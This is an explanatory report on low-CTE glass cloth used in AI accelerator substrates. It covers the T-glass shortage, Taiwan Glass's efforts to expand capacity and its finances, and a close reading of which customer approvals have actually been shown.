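# Taiwan Glass and low-CTE glass cloth for AI chip substrates

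## What low-CTE glass cloth does in an AI chip package, and why it ran short

Low-CTE glass cloth is a thin woven fabric of glass fiber that barely expands when heated. CTE, the coefficient of thermal expansion, is how much a material lengthens per degree of warming, measured in parts per million per kelvin (ppm/K). The cloth stiffens the substrate, the small rigid board that carries a processor and connects it to the circuit board below. Phone and memory chips use it too, but AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models, need far more of it per chip. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) makes about 90% of the cloth, under the name T-glass, and has not made enough to meet demand since late 2024. Taiwan Glass Industry Corp (台玻), long a maker of window and container glass, is among the companies now trying to make up the shortfall. Taiwanese newspapers and brokers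 often call its product T-glass too, although that is the name of Nittobo's glass.

### From yarn to package

The cloth begins in an electric furnace at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Silica expands very little but is hard to melt, so glassmakers normally add other oxides that lower the working temperature but tend to increase expansion. E-glass, the standard electrical grade of glass fiber, is made this way despite the higher expansion. A low-expansion glass keeps more of its silica, so it needs a hotter furnace. The melt runs through a metal plate full of fine nozzles, a winder draws it into filaments, and a mill twists the filaments into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth.

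A laminate maker then soaks the cloth in resin and partly cures the resin to make a sheet called prepreg. It presses prepreg and copper foil together under heat to make copper-clad laminate (CCL), the raw material of circuit boards. Some grades of CCL become the core, or stiff middle layer, of a chip substrate. Panasonic's *高弾性・低熱膨張半導体パッケージ基板材料* lists core laminates from 0.2 to 1.6 mm thick, each available with normal or low-CTE cloth.

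Substrate makers drill the core, plate the holes with copper and add layers of fine wiring on both faces, with an insulating film between the layers. The film usually comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto, so the result is called an ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film) substrate. Intel pioneered the design in the late 1990s for its more powerful microprocessors, according to Fortune (2021). The film has no cloth in it, so the core has to provide most of the stiffness. Memory and phone chips mostly use a thinner carrier, the BT substrate, which is named for its bismaleimide-triazine resin and also needs glass cloth.

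In an accelerator package, processor chips and stacks of memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Solder bumps join the interposer to the ABF substrate, and larger solder balls join the substrate to the circuit board. The chip manufacturer TSMC calls its version of this assembly CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

### Why a large package bends

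When heated, silicon expands about half as much as E-glass and less than a sixth as much as copper. As a package cools after soldering, the substrate would shrink more than the silicon on top of it, but the joints stop the two from sliding past each other, so the assembly curls into a shallow dome with its edges down. Reheating flattens the dome and can bend it the other way. Engineers call this warpage, and *ATMPlace*, a 2025 method for arranging chips inside a package, treats it as a critical measure for assembly yield and reliability. Panasonic's *High modulus Low CTE IC substrate materials* (2023) describes a test package in which 8,464 solder bumps, each 85 µm across, connect a 20 mm chip to its substrate. If the surface bends by even a few tens of micrometres, some bumps may not make contact and others may merge.

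The size of the mismatch follows from a simple formula:

$$\text{length change} = \text{CTE} \times \text{length} \times \text{temperature change}$$

This example heats a 100 mm substrate from 30 to 260 °C, the range over which Panasonic measures warpage. The upper end is about as hot as soldering gets. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) uses a coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE) of 2.6 ppm/K for silicon and 17 ppm/K for copper. Amphenol CDI's *Type “E” Glass* gives E-glass a CTE of 3.0 millionths per degree Fahrenheit, or 5.4 ppm/K. TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) reports a CTE of 2.8 ppm/K for Nittobo's current T-glass.

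| Material | CTE (ppm/K) | Growth of a 100 mm length over 230 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | 2.6 | 60 µm |
| T-glass | 2.8 | 64 µm |
| E-glass | 5.4 | 124 µm |
| Copper | 17 | 391 µm |

E-glass expands 64 µm more than silicon, and T-glass about 5 µm more. These figures treat each CTE as constant, which is only roughly true over such a wide temperature range. They also slightly overstate the mismatch, because the strain at the joints depends on the length of the silicon, which never covers the whole substrate.

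A strip of length L that bends with a steady curvature κ rises at its middle by about κL²/8, so at the same curvature a package twice as long bows four times as much. Real packages do not curve evenly, but the square relationship is a fair guide to why a mismatch in thermal expansion that is tolerable in a phone chip becomes a serious problem in a larger accelerator.

### From the cloth's CTE to the laminate's

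T-glass almost matches silicon, but a laminate made with it does not, because the resin expands much more than the glass. The usual estimate for a mixture weights each ingredient's CTE by its stiffness and its share of the volume:

$$\alpha_{\text{laminate}} = \frac{\alpha_g E_g V_g + \alpha_r E_r V_r}{E_g V_g + E_r V_r}$$

Here α is the CTE, E the stiffness, V the share of the volume, and the subscripts stand for glass (g) and resin (r).

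Panasonic sells one substrate laminate in two versions, which makes a convenient test. In Panasonic's *Semiconductor Device Materials*, R-G515E, with normal cloth, has a CTE of 6–8 ppm/K and a stiffness of 24 GPa. R-G515S, with low-CTE cloth, has 4–6 ppm/K and 28 GPa. The company does not list the glass content, so the calculation needs a guess: suppose glass fills half the volume and half of the yarn runs in the direction of measurement, which makes V_g one quarter. E-glass has a stiffness of about 76 GPa. The lengthwise yarn then supplies 0.25 × 76 = 19 of the laminate's 24 GPa, and everything else (resin, filler, crosswise yarn) supplies 5. The weights are 0.79 and 0.21. For the laminate to come out at 7 ppm/K, the middle of Panasonic's range, everything else must expand by about 13 ppm/K:

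$$0.79 \times 5.4 + 0.21 \times 13 \approx 7$$

Now swap the cloth and leave the rest alone. Suppose the new glass has T-glass's 2.8 ppm/K and a stiffness of 85.5 GPa, the value for S-glass, a high-strength fiber that expands almost equally little. The lengthwise yarn now supplies about 21 GPa, the weights shift to 0.81 and 0.19, and the formula gives

$$0.81 \times 2.8 + 0.19 \times 13 \approx 4.7$$

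That is within Panasonic's range of 4–6 ppm/K, and the predicted stiffness of 26 GPa is close to the measured 28. The guessed glass content has a modest effect on the result, which is 5.2 ppm/K with V_g at 0.2 and 4.3 with V_g at 0.3. Cloth at 2.8 ppm/K therefore gives a laminate nearer 5, and about half of the remaining expansion comes from the resin side. Nittobo plans a version of the glass at 2.0 ppm/K, but by the same arithmetic that 0.8 ppm/K reduction would lower the laminate's figure by only about 0.65 ppm/K.

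Even so, when Panasonic heated a 12.5 mm package from 30 to 260 °C and cooled it again, the version with low-CTE cloth warped about half as much as the one with conventional material (*低熱膨張・極薄対応半導体パッケージ基板材料*, 2024). These are typical values from the company that sells the material, and the package is much smaller than those used for AI chips. Panasonic also reports that low-CTE cloth reduced warping in the 52 mm test package with 8,464 bumps, which is closer to an AI chip package.

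A low-expansion core brings the substrate's expansion closer to the silicon's but further from the motherboard's. Panasonic's *低熱膨張・高実装信頼性半導体パッケージ基板材料* (2022) gives figures of 4 ppm/K for the core and 15 ppm/K for the motherboard. The solder balls between substrate and board have to absorb the difference, and Panasonic addresses this with a resin that flexes slightly. The choices of cloth and resin are therefore linked, which is one reason substrate makers are reluctant to change either.

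### Low-CTE cloth and low-Dk cloth

Circuit boards in AI servers use a different special glass cloth, called low-Dk, which slows and weakens signals less than E-glass cloth does. Dk is a material's dielectric constant, and a signal travels through the material at the speed of light divided by the square root of Dk. The dissipation factor (Df) determines how much of the signal turns into heat on the way. Producers sell low-Dk cloth in generations, and the common ones are Low-Dk1 and Low-Dk2.

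Lin Chia-Yu, the general manager of Taiwan Glass's fiber division, told the Taiwanese outlet TechNews that low-CTE cloth is mainly for chip substrates, while low-Dk cloth goes into the circuit-board layers beneath the AI chips. TrendForce's *What Is Glass Fiber Fabric and Why Is T-Glass Critical* (2025) relays his explanation. The R-G515 figures support this distinction. Changing from normal to low-CTE cloth lowers the laminate's Dk from 4.4 to 4.2, which speeds up a signal by about 2%, and leaves its Df at 0.008. That electrical gain is too small to justify a premium, so buyers are paying for the lower expansion.

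Press reports often confuse low-CTE cloth with low-Dk cloth. TrendForce's *Nittobo Expands Glass-Fiber Output with Nan Ya* (2025) presents T-glass, a low-CTE cloth, as one of the low-Dk fabrics. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, calls Nittobo and Taiwan Glass the world's two largest suppliers of fiberglass cloth, but the article covers both low-CTE and Low-Dk2 cloth. That ranking doesn't show that Taiwan Glass is the second-largest maker of low-CTE cloth. Even Nittobo's market share differs between the two kinds. It is about 90% for T-glass but 60–70% for NER-glass, its second-generation low-Dk product, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). When a newspaper reports that a customer has approved "Taiwan Glass's cloth", a reader has to find out which kind before drawing any conclusion about chip substrates.

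Glass substrates are a separate packaging technology that AMD and Qualcomm are taking up, according to Tom's Hardware. They have little to do with woven cloth.

### Why the cloth ran short

Demand rose first because accelerators grew. Nvidia's Rubin generation has a substrate with a larger area and more layers than its predecessor, TrendForce reported in April 2026, and Counterpoint Research estimates that one AI chip consumes roughly ten times as much substrate material as an ordinary PC chip. Tom's Hardware cites Nvidia figures that put the interposer at 814 mm² in the Hopper generation and 1,700 mm² in Blackwell, the next one. (The Hopper processor itself measures 814 mm², so the comparison is probably of processor silicon. Either way the area doubled.)

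The amount of glass cloth in a substrate depends on its thickness as well as its area. Manufacturers make larger substrates more rigid to keep them flat, and according to TrendForce's November 2025 account, they do this by doubling the T-glass in the core and adding layers. One Panasonic test package is 35 mm square with a 0.7 mm core, and another is 52 mm square with a 1.2 mm core. The larger one is about 50% longer on each side, but it contains 3.8 times as much core laminate and, at the same glass content, 3.8 times as much cloth.

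The supply of T-glass depended on one company, Nittobo. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both put its share at about 90%, and an August 2026 article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* (小島, 2026), puts it at more than 90%. The risk of relying on one supplier was already visible in July 2020, when a fire at one of Nittobo's plants in Fukushima threatened the world's supply of ABF substrates, according to a headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nittobo*.

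Other glassmakers could not easily make up the shortage. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) lists the obstacles: the glass recipe, melting and drawing the fiber, weaving it very thin, and qualification, in which laminate makers, substrate makers and chip companies test and approve a material for a given product. A new furnace therefore adds no usable supply until its yields are acceptable and customers have finished testing. E-glass remains available as a fallback, but it has the higher thermal expansion that the industry was paying to avoid.

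The trade paper DIGITIMES dates the shortage to the end of 2024. Toyo Keizai puts the start somewhat earlier, counting nearly three years of tight supply up to August 2026. Wang and Wang reported in *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* that by July 2025 the shortage was limiting the supply of substrates for CoWoS packages. Tom's Hardware later reported price rises of 20 to 30% and waits of more than 20 weeks for copper-clad laminate, which normally takes 8 to 10. In August 2026, executives at large Japanese laminate makers still told investors that a lack of glass cloth was holding back their sales.

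The shortage also led Nvidia to approach Nittobo directly. Nittobo sells its cloth to laminate makers, several steps away from the chip designers, and one of its executives, Hiroki Kajikawa, told Toyo Keizai that the company used to have no direct dialogue with firms like Nvidia. A circuit-board executive cited in TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* said that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026.

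In November 2025 TrendForce, citing TechNews, reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that said T-glass was going into ABF substrates for accelerators because AI customers could pay more, leaving less for BT substrates. Goldman forecast that BT substrate makers could face a double-digit percentage shortage over the following months to quarters. Wccftech carried the same estimate but described it as a shortage of T-glass supply in general. Both articles rely on the same bank report, so they do not confirm each other, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% upward.

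There is independent evidence of supply problems with BT substrates, though. Taiwanese substrate makers raised prices for BT products containing T-glass by as much as 20%, according to supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, the largest supplier of BT materials, delayed deliveries, and Tom's Hardware traced the problem to CoWoS demand for materials that ABF and BT substrates share. The delays threatened the supply of controller chips for flash memory, and by January 2026 DIGITIMES was describing a T-glass shortage that affected both the memory market and advanced packaging.

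BT buyers faced pressure from both diversion and their own growing needs. Phone and memory packages use very thin cloth, and makers of leading-edge devices have been moving from E-glass to thin T-glass. Tom's Hardware reports that Nittobo had put its expansion into the thicker cloth for AI processors, then found that demand for thin cloth was rising too. Supply was still short in November 2026, although Nittobo planned to raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*.

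## How Taiwan Glass developed the cloth and is adding capacity

Taiwan Glass still earns most of its revenue from other glass, including flat glass made in mainland China, but it is also a large producer of glass fiber cloth. Its chairman, Lin Po-feng, says it has 18 to 20% of the world market for the cloth, counting both ordinary and special grades. It therefore already had furnaces, looms and fiber workers when it started on the special grades.

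According to Central News Agency's *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity* (2026), Lin told the shareholders' meeting of 12 June 2026 that the company began work on low-Dk and low-CTE cloth in 2023 and brought in a foreign technical team as a development partner. The work succeeded in 2024, and customers approved the cloth in 2025. Lin also said that Taiwan Glass has moved some low-end equipment to mainland China and keeps its Taiwan factories for high-end cloth.

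This is the chairman's own summary. The report doesn't name the foreign team, and "success" in 2024 could mean anything from a good trial melt to cloth at a saleable yield. Lin also gave one set of dates for both low-CTE and low-Dk cloth, so the low-CTE cloth may have come earlier or later than the low-Dk.

### How the cloth is made, and where makers lose it

Taiwan Glass discloses little about its process, but all makers of low-CTE cloth face much the same physical constraints, starting with the composition of the glass. E-glass is roughly 54% silica and 14% alumina, and most of the rest is lime and boron oxide, which make it easy to melt. S-glass, the best-documented low-expansion fiber, is about 65% silica, 25% alumina and 10% magnesia, with almost no lime or boron oxide. Low-Dk glass needs a different composition again, with little lime but plenty of boron oxide. A furnace holds one glass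 at a time, and after a switch the maker must discard everything it produces until the new composition stabilizes. A company that makes both low-CTE and low-Dk cloth must therefore divide its furnace capacity between them, even if it reports them as one business.

The main difficulty in the furnace is removing bubbles. Bubbles rise at a speed inversely proportional to the melt's viscosity, and a low-CTE melt is much more viscous than E-glass at the same temperature. Running the furnace hotter makes the melt less viscous but wears away the lining faster, and fragments of lining cause breaks later in production. A bubble that remains in the glass stretches into a hollow filament. A bubble 50 µm across holds enough gas for a channel 2 µm wide and about 2 cm long, ignoring the gas's contraction as it cools. Copper can grow along such a channel in a finished board and short-circuit two plated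 holes, which may be less than a millimetre apart. Cloth with hollow filaments can look perfect, so a maker has to test for them and scrap what fails.

Drawing the filaments is harder too. E-glass flows through the nozzles at about 1,200 °C, while S-glass needs closer to 1,500 °C. The platinum-rhodium alloy nozzle plate sags sooner at the higher temperature. S-glass also starts to crystallize only a little below its drawing temperature, so a slight cold spot can seed crystals that snap a filament. One broken filament usually stops the whole plate, because the loose end tangles with the others. If each of 200 filaments breaks once in 1,000 hours on average, the plate stops about every five hours, and molten glass runs to waste until an operator restarts it.

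Fine filaments cost capacity even when nothing breaks. The mass of glass that one nozzle delivers per second is

$$\dot m = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\rho\, d^2 v$$

where ρ is the density of the glass, d the filament's diameter and v the winding speed. Thick circuit-board cloth uses filaments of about 9 µm and the thinnest cloth about 4 µm. At the same winding speed, the finer filament takes only a fifth as much glass through each nozzle.

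Weaving is difficult mainly because the cloth is thin, whatever the glass. A common thick style, 7628, is about 170 µm thick, while a very thin one, 1027, is about 20 µm thick and has some 75 yarns per inch in each direction. A 50-inch-wide roll of 1027 has about 3,750 lengthwise yarns, and a single broken yarn, slack yarn or tuft of loose filament can spoil the cloth around it. The loom also has to insert more than twice as many crosswise yarns per metre as for 7628. The difficulty of weaving thin cloth matters most for phone and memory packages.

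In the last step, the maker prepares the cloth's surface for resin. A starchy coating protects the yarn on the loom, but it would keep resin off the glass, so the maker burns it away in an oven. The heat weakens the fibers, and any residue harms the insulation. The maker then spreads the yarns flat and applies a silane, a compound that bonds to the glass at one end and to the resin at the other. Thin cloth tears or wrinkles easily during handling. If the silane coverage is patchy, the resin in the laminate may later separate from the glass.

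Losses compound from step to step. If melting, drawing, twisting, weaving and finishing each keep 90% of what they receive, only 59% of the glass ends up as good cloth. At 95% per step, 77% does, which is nearly a third more cloth from the same furnace. These percentages are hypothetical, not Taiwan Glass's, but they show why the number of furnaces or lines is a poor guide to how much a company can ship.

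### Lines, kilns and money

The most specific capacity figure dates from January 2026. *Glass Cloth Emerges as the Next Supply Bottleneck in AI Hardware* (Chen, 2026) reports that Taiwan Glass had committed NT$2.25 billion (about US$71 million) to go from four high-grade production lines to twelve, "effectively tripling capacity and doubling output by 2026".

The tripling is the increase in the number of lines, from four to twelve. The simplest explanation for the doubling is timing. If the eight new lines start up at an even pace through the year, an average of four will be running alongside the original four, which makes eight, twice the starting number. Poor early yields would have a similar effect.

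The two figures could also differ because the type of cloth changed. A nozzle that switches from 9 µm to 4 µm filament delivers a fifth of the weight, but 1027 cloth weighs only about a tenth as much per square metre as 7628, so the same nozzle supplies roughly twice the area. Output can therefore fall in tonnes while rising in square metres. Chen doesn't give a unit or define a line. The budget comes to about NT$280 million for each of the eight lines, which is far too much for a single loom, so a line is more likely to be a furnace with its drawing equipment, or some larger group of machines.

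Taiwan Glass' *Announcement of Board Approval for Kiln Expansion and Cold Repair* (2026), filed on 11 May, covers work at the Taoyuan and Lukang plants at a cost of about NT$2.242 billion, funded by the company's own money and bank loans. The stated purpose is to raise capacity for high-end glass fiber cloth. The filing mentions kilns (furnaces) but gives no figures for lines, tonnes or square metres and no completion date, so it doesn't show how much capacity Chen's twelve lines represent.

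In a cold repair, workers drain a furnace, let it cool and rebuild its lining. This is also a good time to enlarge the furnace or adapt it to glass that melts at a higher temperature, which would fit Lin's plan to switch the Taiwan plants to high-end products. The furnace makes no glass during the repair, so the project may reduce output before increasing it.

A month after the filing, Lin told shareholders that the company would invest another NT$2 billion in 2026 to expand low-Dk and low-CTE capacity. This is probably the May project with the amount rounded, though neither the filing nor the Central News Agency report connects the two. The May sum is also close to January's NT$2.25 billion, so the board may have been formally approving a plan the press had already reported. The three sums total about NT$6.5 billion, but if the May project is the same as either of the others, the total is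 nearer NT$4.3 billion.

A third phase of low-Dk and low-CTE expansion should follow in 2027, according to a September article in the Taiwanese investment magazine 理財周刊, *富喬率先突破前高！玻纖布五雄分歧加劇 建榮、德宏轉弱 台玻仍卡63元關* (2026). The article presented the phase as something for investors to watch, which is weaker evidence than a company timetable.

The largest commitment came at the start of November, when the board approved more than NT$9 billion of fiber cloth expansion in Taiwan and mainland China, according to the broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網, *防彈玻璃？「這大廠」擴產利多 成交量破26萬張 股價逆勢漲逾6%*, 2026). That is four times the January budget, but not all of it should be counted as capacity for chip substrates, because Lin had said that the mainland plants were taking the low-end equipment. Money approved in November will also have added little or no output by December.

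Neither these sums nor the count of twelve lines separates low-CTE cloth from low-Dk cloth. The split could be even or very lopsided, and Taiwan Glass could change it later by switching a furnace to a different glass.

### What the business earns

The sales figures also combine low-CTE cloth with low-Dk cloth. Lin said in June that the two together made up about 40% of the fiber cloth business and were its most profitable products. Analysts cited in TVBS's *日東紡產能吃緊！台玻10月營收年增56% 爆量36萬張飆漲停*, published in November, put the share at 40 to 42%, and fiber cloth as a whole at 40 to 46% of company revenue. These shares imply that low-CTE and low-Dk cloth together make up 16 to 19% of company revenue, or NT$0.9 to 1.1 billion in October 2026. Sales of low-CTE cloth alone must be lower.

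Taiwan Glass (2026) reported that February revenue fell 17% from a year earlier, to NT$2.438 billion, while net profit rose 186%, to NT$133 million. Neither change means much, because the Lunar New Year holiday fell in February in 2026 but mostly in January in 2025, and profit in February 2025 was tiny.

Taiwan Glass reported first-quarter revenue of NT$10.244 billion, a gross margin of 19.2% and an operating margin of 7.9% (Taiwan Glass, 2026). Its gross margin was well below the 36.0% at Fulltech, a Taiwanese glass fiber specialist, according to 理財周刊's *AI 狂潮引爆電子玻璃墊高身價！玻纖布五虎Q1戰報揭曉 「這家」毛利率稱霸群雄* (2026). Traditional glass pulled Taiwan Glass's revenue down to its lowest in four quarters, but net profit rose 60% from the previous quarter. The magazine attributed the increase in profit to a growing share of low-Dk cloth and did not mention low-CTE cloth.

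Profit then rose steeply. SET News puts third-quarter net profit at NT$2.705 billion, or NT$0.93 per share. Earnings for the first nine months were NT$1.53 per share, according to 三立新聞網's *PCB供不應求！「這大廠」2028年訂單已被預訂 目標價上看81元* (2026), which leaves about NT$0.40 for the second quarter. Subtracting the first quarter and October from the ten-month revenue that TVBS reports gives revenue for April to September, and the earnings per share imply the profit:

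| Period in 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Net profit (NT$ billion) | Net margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | 10.2 | 0.59 | 5.8% |
| April–September | 26.2 | about 3.9 | about 15% |

The company took in NT$5.7 billion more revenue and earned about NT$2.7 billion more profit than it would have in two quarters at the January–March rate. Nearly half of the extra revenue became net profit, which is unusual when a manufacturer is only shipping more. Higher prices are the likelier cause, and SET News credits both rising prices and a larger share of high-end cloth. Gains from outside the glass business could also have contributed.

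Revenue rose again in October, to NT$5.566 billion, up 12% on September and 56% on a year earlier. That brought the ten-month total to NT$42.008 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Based on estimates from the analysts in the TVBS report, high-end cloth accounted for at most a quarter of the increase from September, although the analysts credit the increase mainly to it. They think high-end sales grew 13 to 16% from September, which works out at NT$0.10 to 0.15 billion, while total revenue grew by NT$0.60 billion.

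Ordinary E-glass cloth may account for part of Taiwan Glass's profit. 理財周刊 reported that China Jushi, a large Chinese fiber maker, had raised its September prices for standard electronic cloth by about 15% for thick grades and 20% for thin ones. If Taiwan Glass benefited from the same rise, its results are weak evidence of how much low-CTE cloth it sells.

Brokers expect the growth to continue. 三立新聞網's *AI鏈最缺的一環！「這大廠」Q3營收年增飆37% 目標價上看81元* (2026) relays earnings forecasts of NT$2.30 per share for 2026 and NT$4.37 for 2027. 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元* (2026) repeats the 2027 figure and adds a revenue forecast for that year of NT$64.942 billion, up 26%, which implies about NT$51.5 billion for 2026. The company would reach that with revenue of NT$4.7 billion a month in November and December, less than it took in October, so the 2026 forecast looks cautious. Both articles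 call Taiwan Glass's own cloth T-glass.

The more demanding 2027 forecast has earnings rising 90% on 26% more revenue, which again requires nearly half of each extra dollar of revenue to become profit. That is possible while cloth is scarce and prices are high, but much harder if new supply lowers prices.

SET News also reports expectations that Taiwan Glass's "high-end market share" could reach 45%. Lin said in June that Nittobo held more than half of the high-end market, so a 45% share would leave almost nothing for other suppliers. The figure more likely refers to high-end products' share of Taiwan Glass's own cloth sales, which would be a modest increase from 40–42%.

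## Which customers have approved the cloth, and for what

Taiwan Glass says customers approved its low-CTE and low-Dk cloth in 2025, but no customer for the low-CTE cloth has been publicly named. Approval comes in stages. A laminate maker tests the cloth, a substrate maker tests the laminate, and a chip company tests the finished package. A glassmaker that has passed only the first stage can truthfully say customers have certified its cloth, even though the cloth may still be many months from use in AI accelerators.

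### How approval works

The laminate maker first checks the bare cloth's weight, thickness and number of yarns per inch, and looks for broken filaments and stains. To find hollow filaments, a technician soaks the cloth in a liquid that bends light as much as the glass does. Solid filaments almost vanish, while the gas inside hollow ones shows up as fine lines. The laminate maker then presses the cloth into trial laminate, warms a small piece under a probe that records its change in length, and floats other pieces on molten solder to see whether the layers separate.

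The slowest test at this stage detects copper growing along the fibers. The laminate maker drills and plates rows of closely spaced holes, applies a voltage between them in hot, humid air, and watches for a drop in electrical resistance. A typical run lasts 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six weeks.

The substrate maker needs to know how the laminate will behave on its production line. *Advanced Substrate Materials for 2.xD/Next-Gen. Package*, a product sheet for the core laminate MCL-E-795G, covers several relevant properties, including how much a 1 mm laminate changes size when the copper is etched off and the laminate is baked twice at 180 °C, for an hour each time. Substrate makers process many units together on panels about half a metre wide. If a 500 mm panel shrinks by 0.01%, its edges move 25 µm towards the centre, which is enough for a small laser-drilled hole to run off its copper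 pad. The substrate maker can rescale its patterns to allow for shrinkage only if the shrinkage is the same every time, so the cloth has to be consistent from roll to roll.

Uniform thickness matters because the fine wiring layers follow any waviness in the core. The substrate maker also drills trial panels, since low-expansion glass tends to wear out drill bits faster than E-glass, and a worn bit leaves rough or misplaced holes. It then checks warpage on a test package. The test package in the product sheet is 40 mm square with a 20 mm chip, and it warps 12% less with a new low-expansion resin. Because the resin affects warpage, a cloth that passes in one laminate needs new tests in another.

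The chip company and its packaging contractors then mount chips on the substrate and measure how the package bends as it heats to soldering temperature and cools again. Reliability tests follow, usually on samples from several production lots. Two common ones are up to 1,000 temperature swings between about −55 and 125 °C, which take up to about three weeks at two swings an hour, and 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, which is about six weeks.

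Companies rarely publish how long the whole sequence takes. If each of the three stages includes one 1,000-hour test and the stages run one after another, the tests alone take 18 weeks. Making the trial cloth, laminate, substrates and packages could easily take another 18 weeks, and a failure may mean starting over with new cloth. So a reasonable guess is about a year from first sample to approved package, although customers who are short of material can run some stages in parallel.

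Approval at one stage doesn't guarantee orders at the next, partly because substrate makers choose their own laminate suppliers. In August 2025 the Korean substrate maker Samsung Electro-Mechanics (Semco) appointed Mitsubishi and Resonac as its primary suppliers of copper-clad laminate and other key materials, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Resonac*. A cloth approved only by Taiwanese laminate makers would have little chance of reaching Semco's substrates.

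Approvals also apply to particular products. A Korean chip company has certified Ventec's heat-resistant laminate for mass production, but customers are still testing Ventec's high-speed laminates for AI servers, according to SET News's *半導體測試板量產！摩爾蔡慶龍點名「他」 Q3賺6元創高* (2026).

Chip companies normally have little reason to approve a second cloth. The cloth is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost, but a package failure can ruin expensive processors and memory. The shortage has given companies worried about supply a strong motive to test an alternative, though a test can still take 1,000 hours. By June 2025, senior executives from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft were making frequent visits to Nittobo to secure low-CTE cloth, DIGITIMES reported.

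### The public claims in date order

The earliest and boldest claim came on 26 August 2025, when Wang and Chen reported in *Taiwan Glass enters AI server supply chain amid transformation challenges* that the company had entered the supply chain "led by Nvidia" and become a key materials manufacturer for CoWoS substrates. The mention of substrates points to low-CTE cloth. However, a company could enter Nvidia's supply chain without Nvidia approving its cloth for a chip package, for example by selling low-Dk cloth to a laminate maker whose boards go into Nvidia servers.

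The broker KGI makes a narrower claim in a report dated the next day, *AI 伺服器帶動 PCB 上游原物料及設備升級* (2025). In a paragraph about low-Dk cloth for AI servers, KGI says that major Taiwanese laminate makers had approved Taiwan Glass and its rival Fulltech, and that Taiwan Glass had become the third company to develop low-Dk cloth, after American and Japanese producers. KGI adds that Taiwan Glass expected to have more than 30% of the low-Dk market by the end of 2025.

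On 24 November 2025, TrendForce, citing TechNews, made almost the same claim as KGI. It said that major local laminate makers had certified both companies and that Taiwan Glass had "just" become the third in the world to produce low-Dk cloth. The two claims are so similar that they probably share an origin, in which case the approval was for low-Dk cloth and was at least three months old. The customers also fit that reading, since Taiwan's largest laminate makers mainly supply circuit boards, while Japanese companies such as Resonac, Mitsubishi Gas Chemical and Panasonic are prominent in laminate for substrate cores. Readers could easily take the approval to be for low-CTE cloth, though, because the article is mainly about T-glass and this passage comes right after one on the T-glass shortage.

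In a January 2026 article, Chen describes Taiwan Glass's expansion, then writes: "With Low-CTE certification in hand, competitors such as Fulltech" and Glotech are also investing more. Read literally, this means the competitors have the certification. Chen may have meant Taiwan Glass, since the paragraph is about that company, but the sentence is too ambiguous to count as evidence for either. The same article describes Nittobo as the only supplier with scale, process control and quality certification at the most advanced level of low-CTE production. Taiwan Glass could still have had approval for a less demanding grade.

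Taiwan Glass' *Handbook for 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (May 2026) makes the company's strongest claim, that major global customers have "widely certified and adopted" both its low-Dk and its low-CTE cloth. This claim is in the section on business prospects. The research section, about a page earlier, gives a reason to doubt it by stating that the company "is developing" low-CTE cloth for chip substrates. That section describes existing production lines for low-Dk cloth and work on better versions, but mentions no existing lines for low-CTE cloth.

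The two passages could both be true if the company was selling one low-CTE grade while developing another, perhaps a thinner one, since the research section refers to the trend toward thinner substrates. The handbook is also a translation from Chinese, whose verbs do not mark tense, so "is developing" might be a mistake for "has developed". Still, the simplest reading is that low-Dk cloth was an established product by early 2026 and low-CTE cloth was at an earlier stage.

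Central News Agency's June 2026 report of the chairman's statement to shareholders doesn't say which customers approved which cloth in 2025. If he meant the laminate makers in KGI's report, his statement adds little information about chip substrates.

The clearest claim that customers have approved Taiwan Glass's low-CTE cloth came on 26 October 2026, when SET News relayed a Taiwanese broker's view that the company's "T-glass" had passed certification with domestic and foreign manufacturers. The broker treated T-glass separately from low-Dk cloth. If the foreign manufacturers include one of the Japanese laminate makers, the approval would open a route into ABF substrates. But "manufacturers" could mean laminate makers, substrate makers or chip companies, and the foreign ones need not be Japanese.

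The table shows how much each claim establishes. "Confirmed" means that Taiwan Glass made the claim itself. None has public confirmation from a customer.

| Date | Source | Cloth | Stage of approval | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 Aug 2025 | Wang and Chen | Probably low-CTE | Not stated | Reported by the press |
| 27 Aug 2025 | KGI | Low-Dk | Laminate makers | Reported by analysts |
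| 24 Nov 2025 | TrendForce | Probably low-Dk | Laminate makers | Reported by the press |
| 19 Jan 2026 | Chen | Low-CTE, but unclear whose | Not stated | Reported by the press |
| 12 May 2026 | Taiwan Glass | Both | Not stated | Confirmed by Taiwan Glass |
| 12 June 2026 | Central News Agency | Both | Not stated | Confirmed by Taiwan Glass's chairman |
| 26 Oct 2026 | SET News | Low-CTE | Not stated | Reported by analysts |

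Together, the claims make it likely that at least one customer has approved the low-CTE cloth for some use, but they do not show that it has passed the final stage for an AI chip package.

### Who the customers might be

No AI accelerator is publicly known to use Taiwan Glass's low-CTE cloth. These claims mention only one chip company, Nvidia, and no substrate makers. Wang and Chen call Nvidia the leader of a supply chain but don't say it approved the cloth.

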